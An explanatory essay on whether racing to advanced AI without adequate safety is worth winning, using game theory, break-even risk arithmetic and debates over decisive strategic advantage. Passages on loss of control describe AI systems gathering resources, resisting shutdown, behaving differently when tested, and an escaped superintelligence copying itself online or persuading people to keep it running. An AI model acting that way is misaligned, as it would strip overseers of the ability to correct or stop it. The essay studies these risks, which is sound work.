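# Is a race to advanced AI worth winning without adequate safety, and when will developers race?

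## What an AI race is

An AI race is a contest between companies or states to build more advanced artificial intelligence before their rivals do. The phrase can refer to *racing*, which is a behavior, or to a *race incentive*, which is a feature of a developer's situation. A developer races when it goes as fast as it can to beat a rival and accepts less safety for more speed. It has a race incentive when racing would serve its own interest, even if it isn't racing. A developer may also race when doing so doesn't serve its interest.

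The usual prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Public models had not reached AGI by late 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that six of them had tried real tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities ranking. The next step is superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some people expect it to follow soon after AGI, because AGI could do AI research itself.

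An AI system is aligned, roughly, if it acts as its designers or users intend. Loss of control occurs when a system pursues aims its developers did not intend and nobody can correct or stop it any more. A misaligned system that people can still switch off and retrain may be dangerous, but they have not lost control of it. In this debate, "adequate safety" means enough work on alignment and oversight that a developer has good grounds to expect to stay in control.

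### The competitors in December 2026

Companies build most advanced AI, and American companies lead. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on 17 November (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Astra had just overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, also train large models. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covered new releases from both in July, including Grok 4.5, and SpaceXAI had released Grok 4.6 by 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

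The main Chinese developers are Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Xiaomi. Several publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, so anyone with the hardware can run the models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag by taking the best open-weight model's score and finding the day a closed public model first reached it. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this method. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Both figures exclude models that laboratories have built but not released.

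Who is ahead, and by how much, also depends on the tests used, and this matters for any argument based on the size of a lead. On 24 October, Franzen reported that Kimi had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index (*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). Three days later, Artificial Analysis switched to a new set of tests, on which Kimi scored 46 points and GPT-6 Astra scored 57 (*Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*, 2026).

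The American and Chinese governments compete as well, mostly by helping their own companies and hindering the other side's. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine firms on how responsibly they handle the risks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai, SpaceXAI (listed as xAI) and the French company Mistral, which trails the leaders. Existential safety, which includes provisions against loss of control, was the industry's weakest category, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

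### Two questions with separate answers

Whether winning an AI race is worth anything without adequate safety depends on what a company or country would have if it reached AGI first and could not control it. Developers' decisions about whether to race depend on what they believe, what they fear from each other and who pays them for what.

Developers may race even when winning isn't worth it. They may overestimate the prize, or they may profit from the race itself, for example by selling shares in their companies, whatever the prize turns out to be worth. In an essay for TIME, *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts similarly argued that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors who want fame and fortune may care a great deal. We therefore always need to specify for whom a race is worth winning.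 Developers may also choose not to race for a prize that is worth winning, because each trusts the others to wait.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people do from what is in their interest to do. People who hear that AI may not be an arms race tend to answer that the companies are plainly racing, and that the companies say so themselves. Grace grants that this is a fair response, but compares the situation to chess champions playing chess aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Although they are playing chess, the event is not a chess tournament in the sense that matters, and if they came to win, their strategy is a mistake.

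The definition of "race" matters because developers use the word to justify imposing large risks on other people and giving up on agreements with rivals. They justify the risks by arguing that so much depends on winning, and they justify giving up on agreements by arguing that their rivals' incentives commit them to speed, whatever they are offered. Both arguments require a real incentive to race, and the fact that everyone is moving fast doesn't show that one exists.

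Grace compares an AI race to a set of cities, each hauling a huge wooden horse through its own gates. Each city hurries because its enemies are hauling horses too, and might outclass it with whatever is inside. Every horse may hold treasure or enemy agents. Grace adds that in the case of AI, people can be fairly sure there are agents of some sort inside, but not at all sure of their loyalty. Citizens can learn a lot about their neighbours from the news that they are pulling in a horse, but they can't learn what the horses contain, which they would want to know before helping to drag the biggest one into the town square.

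Readers of *AI as a Trojan horse race* on the forum LessWrong pointed out a flaw in its image of the race. It puts each horse behind separate walls, as if a rival's uncontrolled AI would destroy only the rival. One commenter proposed putting all the competitors in a single city, where they drag horses into different districts. Another considered the four possible outcomes of coming first or second when the winning superintelligence is aligned or unaligned. If it is aligned, the developer that comes first gets nearly everything and the one that comes second is at the winner's mercy. If it is unaligned, everyone is at the superintelligence's mercy, whoever built it. The commenter concluded that the only rational strategies are to play as hard as possible or to find a way to stop the whole game.

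The commenters are right about the walls, but "play as hard as possible" follows only if speed doesn't affect the odds of alignment, and most of the disagreement is about whether it does. If hurrying makes a developer somewhat more likely to be first but makes everybody a good deal more likely to end up with an unaligned system, going slowly can be the better choice, even with the same four endings. An analogy in Grace's 2023 essay fits this better than the horses do. A crowd stands on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that although a sprint might break the ice, Bob may be about to sprint, and less carefully. Everyone shares the danger from the start, and each extra sprinter adds to it.

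The essay also lists what would decide the matter: how much going slower improves safety, how much one party's precautions protect the others, whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster, how much the danger grows when more parties speed up, and how the others respond. None of these can be inferred from how fast anyone is currently moving.

### The finishing line

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines racing more strictly. An actor races to AGI if its main motive in frontier AI is to speed up its own development so that it gets to AGI faster than others. Unless weightier considerations prevent it, such an actor avoids rules and promises that would slow it down and tries to slow its competitors. A company that hurries because customers pay more for better models is not racing under this definition, however fast it moves.

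Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also pick out the assumptions that usually stand behind the advice to race:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it while rivals do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to dominate all rivals.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gets that advantage.
- Somebody else is racing already, or probably will.

The assumption about a decisive advantage also gives the race a finishing line. They argue that a race needs a clearly defined goal state, and point out that there is no such thing as a GDP race. Countries want to grow faster than their neighbours, but no level of output ends the contest, and a country that falls behind this decade can catch up in the next. If AI turned out to be like that, being ahead would still be useful, but being behind would be much less frightening, and the case for accepting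 danger in order to be first would be much weaker.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, think AI development has no finish line. The White House's AI Action Plan compares the contest with China to the space race. They reply that the space race had a clear goal, planting a flag on the Moon, whereas AI developers keep building up capabilities that competitors copy. They see one possible exception, AI that improves itself so quickly that the leader's advantage compounds, but they doubt that the returns would be steep enough. Whether AI development has a finish line therefore depends largely on whether a developer can gain a decisive advantage. If none can, the contest is ordinary industrial competition, in which firms still cut corners but no single date decides the outcome.

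### Three games

Game theory can describe when developers have an incentive to race. Suppose there are two developers, and each either races or holds back. Each developer faces four possible outcomes: both hold back, both race, it races alone, or it holds back alone. Its incentive to race depends on how it ranks these outcomes. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own.

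In a **prisoner's dilemma**, each developer's best outcome is to race alone, followed by both holding back, both racing, and holding back alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give these outcomes the values 4, 3, 2 and 0, and warn that only the order is meaningful. A developer gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back if its rival holds back, and 2 by racing and 0 by holding back if its rival races. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road face the same problem. Either can take the other's customers by cutting its price, so both cut, and each keeps the customers it had but earns less from them.

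In a **stag hunt**, also called a trust dilemma, each side's preferred outcome is that both hold back. Two groups at neighbouring tables in a small restaurant can face this situation. If both talk quietly, everyone can hear without straining, and neither group gains by shouting. If one table gets loud, the other has to raise its voice to hear its own conversation. Quiet at both tables is an equilibrium, and so is noise at both. Everybody prefers the quiet one, but doubt about whether the other table will stay quiet can keep them from it.

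**Chicken** has a different worst outcome. Two drivers meet head-on in a lane with room for one car. Each wants the other to reverse but would rather reverse than crash, so a driver does best to give way if the other clearly will not stop. In the two equilibria, one driver goes ahead and the other yields. But both may try to go ahead, in which case they crash.

| Game | Best | Second | Third | Worst | Nash equilibria |
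|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone | Both race |
| Stag hunt | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Both hold back; both race |
| Chicken | Race alone | Both hold back | Hold back alone | Both race | One races and the other holds back |

(The last column leaves out players who choose at random, as someone might by tossing a coin.)

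Whether a developer has an incentive to race depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, it has one whatever its rival does; in a stag hunt, only if the rival races; in chicken, only if the rival does not. Which game describes AI is disputed, and small changes in how developers rank the outcomes turn one game into another. If they come to prefer that both hold back over racing alone, perhaps because racing alone looks dangerous even for the one who does it, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. If instead they come to prefer losing to a careless rival over a race in which both are careless, it becomes chicken. If both preferences change, holding back is better whatever the rival does. Developers then have no incentive to race, even if all of them are racing, and Grace suggested in 2023 that AI might be such a case.

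## Why winning without control may be worthless

That would be true if first place brought the winner nothing good. Several writers argue that it would not, because the winner could not control what it had built. We can call this the futility argument:

- Whoever wins the race has to deploy the AI, since an AI that nobody uses confers no advantage.
- Nobody can control an AI that powerful with the methods now available.
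- When control fails, everyone loses, including the winner.
- So first place is worth nothing.

The claim about deployment is mostly right. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, note that nuclear weapons need people to operate them, whereas much of an ASI's military value would come from its ability to act on its own. A winner that keeps its AI locked in a data centre therefore gives up most of what it raced for. But the winner can delay deployment for a while. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, treats the date AGI becomes possible and the date its owner deploys it as separate choices. He often recommends a gap of months or a few years to study the actual system. So the argument needs the stronger claim that no feasible pause would be long enough for the winner to get the AI under control.

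Nobody may be able to control an advanced AI system, partly because developers train AI systems largely by rewarding behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that frontier models can frequently detect when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour in response. This makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how a system will behave elsewhere. Almost any goal also gives a capable system a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off.

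These reasons to worry don't amount to proof. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk (a risk of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) or that it poses none. The claim is also about future systems. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's systems incapable of making humanity lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), published after a much-discussed post by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, reported that there was still no plan for later systems in September.

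If control fails, the damage may spread beyond the AI's builder, as readers of Grace's Trojan horse essay pointed out. Rendall and colleagues describe an escaped superintelligence copying itself across the internet or persuading people to leave it plugged in. This assumes a very strong AI, though. A weaker system that escaped its developers' control might do terrible damage at home without destroying the rival.

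If all three claims hold, nobody should need a treaty to stay out of the race. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, compares AI that ruins its makers to a machine for spreading caviar on roads. People could build one by mistake, but they have no fundamental economic incentive to.

### Three versions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most sweeping version of the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its online supplement, they argue that the "good guys" should not hurry to get the lead (*Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, 2025). Learning to align AI would normally take a lot of trial and error, they say, and superintelligence leaves no room for error. They compare AI engineers unfavourably with the operators at Chernobyl, who neglected their safety manual but at least had one, along with a well-understood reactor. They add that good intentions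 don't help, because an AI doesn't automatically take on the preferences of whoever builds it.

On this view, it doesn't matter who builds superintelligence, because everyone's chance of keeping control of it is close to zero. If a careful developer had a 30 percent chance and a careless one had 5 percent, it would matter a lot who built it, though the world would be far better off if neither did.

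In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark responds to a strategy set out by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in which a coalition of democracies scales up AI quickly and gains a clear advantage over its adversaries. Tegmark calls this a suicide race, meaning that both sides lose massively if either one crosses the finish line, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), he applies the same label to a proposal to Congress for a government AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

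His argument depends on whether AGI arrives before anyone learns to control it, not on exactly when it arrives. He thinks it probably will, and points out that companies spend much less on control than on capabilities, and that most alignment work trains language models not to *say* bad things rather than not to *want* them. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan. He argues that a company claiming to have a secret plan is lying, because if it lost the race it would much prefer its rivals to have the plan too. I find this suggestive but not decisive, since a company that expects to win might still keep its plan secret.

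Tegmark grants that supporters of the coalition strategy agree with him that smarter-than-human AI could take over. But they predict that they won't lose control, so they disagree with him about how likely loss of control is.

Katzke and Futerman try to do without one. They take no position on how likely loss of control is. Instead they take the racers' own belief, that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and ask what else would then be true:

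- **An accident would be disastrous.** An AI that could defeat every other army could also defeat the army of the state that built it.
- **An accident would be more likely.** If capabilities grew gradually, rivals could keep up or interfere, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap. After a sudden leap, old control methods may not work and researchers have little time to invent new ones. The race also draws money and people away from control research.

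A racer would struggle to reject the point about disaster, but the point about likelihood is less conclusive. Katzke and Futerman show that the danger is greater if the prize is decisive, but a racer could accept their whole argument and still put the chance of losing control at 2 percent. Their argument also doesn't apply to people who want to lead in AI for ordinary economic reasons. They say themselves that the United States could pursue a general technological advantage without racing to ASI.

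### How much danger a lone builder should accept

Whether 2 percent is too much depends on what the builder stands to win and lose. Suppose one developer is deciding whether to build, with no rival in sight. If nobody builds, the outcome counts as 0. If the developer builds and keeps control, it gains W. If it builds and loses control, the result is a catastrophe and it loses D. With a chance *p* of catastrophe, building is worth on average

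(1 − *p*) × W − *p* × D

which is above zero only if

*p* < W / (W + D).

Take W = 1 and D = 9, so that a catastrophe is nine times as bad as a safe win is good. The break-even chance is 1/10, or 10 percent. At exactly that chance, the developer has a 90 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 10 percent chance of losing 9, and the two cancel out. Here is how the answer moves with D:

| D (with W = 1) | Break-even chance of catastrophe | Value of building if the chance is 10% |
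|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.5 |
| 9 | 10% | 0 |
| 19 | 5% | −1 |
| 99 | 1% | −9 |

Winning is literally worthless only at the break-even chance. Above it, trying to win is worse than worthless.

The risk a builder should tolerate depends only on the ratio of D to W, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. The argument that ASI's power makes the race worth almost any danger therefore fails if that power makes a safe win and a catastrophe bigger in the same proportion. If Katzke and Futerman are right, the risk itself would also be higher.

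A chance of catastrophe below break-even doesn't show that the developer should hurry, either. With W = 1 and D = 9, each extra percentage point lowers the expected value by a tenth of a safe win. A developer facing a 5 percent chance should build if the alternative is never building. But it should not take shortcuts that raise the chance to 8 percent unless arriving sooner is worth about a third of a safe win.

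### What people think the chance is

The best-known estimates put the chance of disaster from AI at 10 percent or more. In September 2025, Amodei gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go really well, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Elon Musk has put the chance of doom at around 20 percent. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 percent, according to Fortune (2026). An Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 percent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

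Surveyed researchers are less pessimistic, but not by an enormous factor. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey of thousands of AI researchers gives a median estimate in 2023 of a 5 percent chance of human extinction or something similar, and 10 percent on one version of the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the survey framed its questions. AI Impacts replies that it asked in two different ways, across four precise questions, and got similar answers. This helps address concerns about wording, but does less to address the concern that researchers have no good way of knowing the probability.

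We can turn the formula round and ask how bad a catastrophe could be, relative to a safe win, before building stopped being worthwhile at each estimate:

| Whose estimate | Chance | Largest D at which building pays (W = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyed researchers, median | 5% | 19 |
| Hinton | 10–20% | 9 to 4 |
| Musk | about 20% | 4 |
| Amodei | 25% | 3 |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | 0.0001 |

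I think most people would say that everyone dying is more than three times as bad as a safe win is good. If so, by Amodei's number, a lone builder shouldn't build. But his "really, really badly" covers more than extinction, so the right D for his estimate may be smaller.

The table's estimates have other limits. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is making a wild guess. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind told Fortune that the risk is "not zero" and that she could only guess beyond that. The estimates also cover the future of AI as a whole, including whatever people do to make it safer. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but expects humanity to rally as it rises, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). A developer deciding whether to build ASI with today's methods needs the chance of catastrophe without that response,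 which is presumably higher. Some people also think the risk has become more urgent. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

The futility argument is weaker if the chance of catastrophe is tiny. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, nobody can currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. That's a fair reply to Fearon, but it doesn't establish how likely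 catastrophe is. If the chance is one in a thousand, the futility argument fails unless D is about a thousand times W.

### If the prize is a much longer life

Someone could instead accept a high chance of catastrophe but object that W is enormous. Bostrom's 2026 paper makes this argument most carefully, which is surprising because he did much to make people worry about superintelligence. He observes that about 170,000 people die every day, so one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette, where the player starts out healthy.

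Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a safe superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. They would then live about 1,400 more years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *p*, it raises life expectancy whenever *p* is below 97.1 percent, because (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is then more than 40. The break-even formula gives the same threshold, since a safe win adds 1,360 years, a catastrophe takes away 40, and 1,360/(1,360 + 40) is 97.1 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even probability would be 20/(20 + 40), or 33.3 percent.

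So far the choice is between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom lets people wait while safety improves, the best delay depends on how quickly the risk falls. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
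| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8.1 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 15.5 years |
| 50% | Wait 6.8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.8 years |
| 90% | Wait 8.2 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 2.0 years |

In one row of the table, the risk that launching kills everyone falls by a tenth each year. Someone with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5 percent chance of dying in any one year. If the launch risk is 50 percent, waiting a year lowers it by 5 percentage points, which is well worth a 2.5 percent chance of dying first. At 20 percent, waiting a year lowers it by only 2 points, which is barely worth it. The table implies that, under the model, people in this row should launch once the risk has fallen to about 19 percent.

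Even on its own terms, this conclusion assumes that the 1,000th year of life is worth as much as the coming one. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3 percent a year, which shrinks the 40 years to the equivalent of about 18 and the 1,400 years to about 33. The acceptable risk for a now-or-never launch then drops from 97 percent to about 44 percent. That's still very high, but it would rule out launching at a 50 percent risk if safety weren't improving.

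Olle Häggström, a mathematician who has long written about existential risk, objects to what the model leaves out. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes three complaints:

- Bostrom counts only people alive today, although many people care about future generations.
- He assumes that people want to maximise their own well-being, when most of them would think it mad to accept a 20 percent chance of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000.
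- He says nothing about consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step.

Bostrom acknowledges that he counts only existing people and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström doesn't think these caveats excuse Bostrom, given what he chose to publish first. I think the complaint about consent is the most important, because a patient who chooses risky surgery risks his own life, while a company or government that wins a race makes the choice for everyone.

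The medical case also weakens if people can get much of the medicine without superintelligence. Tegmark argues that "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals, could deliver almost everything that excites people about AI, and that waiting a couple of decades for AGI would be worth it. Bostrom doubts that near-AGI systems would cut death rates quickly, because clinical trials and reaching everyone take time. But he accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments would strengthen the case for waiting. He thinks it might make sense to wait as long as 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years.

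### If the prize is a vast future

Counting future people would make W larger still. If humanity could flourish for millions of years with superintelligence and would achieve little without it, a very risky launch might look better than never launching, but the developer could also launch later.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent now and would be 10 percent in ten years. If the future is a million years long, waiting those ten years gives up a thousandth of a percent of it but raises the chance of having that future by 10 percentage points. A vast future is therefore a reason to take more care, because the benefit of reaching it a decade sooner is tiny by comparison. Bostrom reached a similar result in 2003, concluding that from this perspective even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. He gets a different answer in 2026 mainly because he is asking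 about different people.

### What waiting costs

Delay could have downsides even for people who care mostly about the long-term future. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence could reduce other existential risks, such as those from synthetic biology, so waiting leaves people exposed to them for longer. He concludes that delay tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the other risks, and to increase the total if the risk from AI is relatively low.

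Suppose, for illustration, that all other risks total 0.1 percent a year and that a safe superintelligence would remove them. Delaying it by ten years then adds about 1 percentage point of risk. The delay is worthwhile if ten years of safety work would reduce the risk from AI by more than 1 point. If that risk is anywhere near 10 percent, this seems like a modest requirement.

The comparison looks different to someone who cares only about his own survival, because his yearly chance of dying is about 2.5 percent, not 0.1 percent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should be willing to accept higher risks. This is worrying because the people who decide when to launch may be selfish.

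Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. It might come too early, making people less willing to pause when it would help. It might shift the work to less careful developers. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI leaps forward when it ends. Or a temporary pause might turn into a permanent ban. These are good reasons to be careful about how to pause, but they do little to justify building at a 20 or 30 percent risk, and the concern about less careful developers doesn't apply to a lone builder, who has no rivals.

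### Worse than nobody building, or worse than letting a rival build?

So far we have compared building with nobody building. A developer in a race will say that nobody building isn't an option. People who make the futility argument often go from "building is worse than nobody building" to "building is worse than letting the rival build", but the second claim doesn't follow from the first.

Suppose again that W = 1 and D = 9, and that the developer has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds, which is three times the break-even chance. Suppose also that the rival will certainly build if the developer doesn't.

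| What happens | Average value to the developer |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds | 0 |
| The developer builds, with a 30% chance of catastrophe | −2.0 |
| The rival builds, with a 30% chance of catastrophe | −2.7 |
| The rival builds, with a 20% chance of catastrophe | −1.8 |
| The rival builds, with a 30% chance, and its safe win is as bad as a catastrophe | −9.0 |

(Except in the last row, the developer doesn't mind if the rival wins safely.)

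Building is much worse than nobody building, but better than standing aside for an equally dangerous rival. If the rival is somewhat safer, standing aside is better. If catastrophe is certain whoever builds, building and standing aside both come to −9, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares can say that it doesn't matter who wins. They want all developers to stop, not just one while the others continue, and they think this might not be very hard.

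The last row describes the situation that drives governments to race. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds ASI. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, and it considers a Chinese victory just as bad as loss of control. A state that puts its own survival first will then build, since 10 percent is less than 20. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who reason this way, like Cold Warriors who said "Better dead than Red", could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. If two powers each ran an independent 10 percent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 19 percent.

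A rival's victory may not be as bad as that. Faced with the possibility that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. But one reader of *The Hopium Wars* suggested that much of the disagreement is about whether loss of control is a greater danger than more or less eternal authoritarianism. Rendall and colleagues accept that it is reasonable to fear that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last, but they add that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. If so, winning safely is worth less than it looks, and the gap between winning and losing is smaller than the last row implies.

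Without relying on Compton's view, Katzke and Futerman argue that even a state that cares only about its own survival would rather hold back if it believed that its rival would too. The chance that China builds ASI depends partly on what the United States does, and Tegmark thinks an American sprint would virtually guarantee a Chinese one. If he's right, racing raises the 20 percent chance that was supposed to justify it in the example.

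## How much it is worth to be first with an AI that can be controlled

Suppose developers have solved control, so that whoever builds AGI or ASI can correct it and stop it. A developer's gain from racing is then how much better off it would be coming first than coming second. If a rival's safe success would be almost as good for the developer as its own, it has little reason to race, however beneficial the technology is.

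Suppose a developer values a catastrophe at 0 and its own safe win at 1. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the developer's *enmity*. At an enmity of 0, the developer doesn't care who wins safely. At 0.2, a rival's safe win is worth 0.8, so coming first adds only 0.2. At 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a catastrophe.

Enmity depends heavily on whether the winner gets a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use Nick Bostrom's demanding 2014 definition, which requires an advantage large enough for "complete world domination".

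### How a few months could become decisive

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made one of the most influential cases for the value of being first in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. The argument starts with AI that can do AI research. The leader uses huge numbers of copies to develop better AI, which then does the research even better.

Automating AI research could turn a short lead into a large gap. Suppose two developers are six months apart, and research goes ten times faster once AIs do all of it. The leader reaches that point first and spends the next six months working at the higher speed. When the follower reaches it, still six months behind, the leader has made further progress that would have taken five years at the old pace.

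Aschenbrenner expects a lead in AI to become a lead in weapons, because he thinks superintelligence will squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would be worth at least 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress. He thinks the American-led coalition had roughly that big a technological lead over Iraq in the Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks even a lead of months might be enough if AI improves so fast that months separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones.

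He also expects economic dominance, because robots could build more robots and growth could reach tens of percent a year. An economy that grows by 30 percent a year is almost 14 times as large after a decade, compared with about a third larger at 3 percent a year.

Amodei makes a more cautious version of the argument in a passage that appears in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*. He wrote that if China can't get millions of chips, the United States and its allies will live in a "unipolar world" at least for a while, and "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help make smarter AI. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) reports that he has also spoken of an "eternal 1991", in which the West would permanently keep the position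 it had when the Soviet Union fell.

His company now bases its case on chips. Anthropic argues in *2028* (2026) that more computing power allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms and then to models that help build their successors. It thinks that tighter export controls and a crackdown on copying could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that a government could deploy some new military capabilities within weeks. But it warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It wants a long lead without claiming that the lead would be decisive in Bostrom's sense.

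### Why second place may not be so bad

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander asks who won the electricity race. Perhaps Thomas Edison did, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich from cars, but Toyota is now as important as the companies they founded.

Alexander thinks a lead in AI is usually more like a lead in stealth bombers than in nuclear weapons. A country either had nuclear weapons or didn't, but when the United States invented stealth bombers, its enemies had planes that were only somewhat less stealthy. Similarly, a country two years behind in AI would have worse AI rather than none. The exception is a fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead could give a country technology as advanced as starships. Alexander is sceptical of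 a fast takeoff, partly because computing power often limits progress.

Alexander also complains that people say alignment doesn't matter because AI is just another technology, and then say nobody can slow down for alignment because the race is too important to lose. Pointing out this inconsistency is a good objection to anyone who makes both claims, but it doesn't apply to someone who takes alignment seriously and thinks a two-year lead could matter a lot even without a fast takeoff. Alexander accepts that such a lead might decide a badly timed war.

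Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related point by numbering the levels of capability that AI passes through. People who expect a decisive advantage seem to imagine some level that dominates every level below it. But perhaps level 30 dominates only a rival stuck at level 15, and a rival at level 29 is nearly as strong. The winner then needs a big lead, and several things make big leads hard to get:

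- Extra computing power and data may bring smaller and smaller improvements, which makes catching up easier than pushing ahead.
- Rivals can steal a model's weights. On a five-level scale of security, where the top level means withstanding the most determined state attackers, AI companies were at about level 2 or 3 in 2025.
- Rivals can also *distil* a model, which means training their own on its answers.
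- Armies need large numbers of good weapons, and a brilliant design for a drone is not much use until somebody has built thousands of them.

Advocates of racing agree with sceptics that Chinese developers can copy American AI. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China could trivially infiltrate American laboratories, and Anthropic says that Chinese developers have stayed close partly through distillation and loopholes in chip controls. Sceptics infer that the American lead won't last, but advocates conclude that America should protect it better.

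Whoever steals a model still needs chips to run it. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with stricter controls, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If theft gave both countries the same model, America could run about 11 copies for every Chinese one. With 11 times as many AI researchers, America might pull ahead again.

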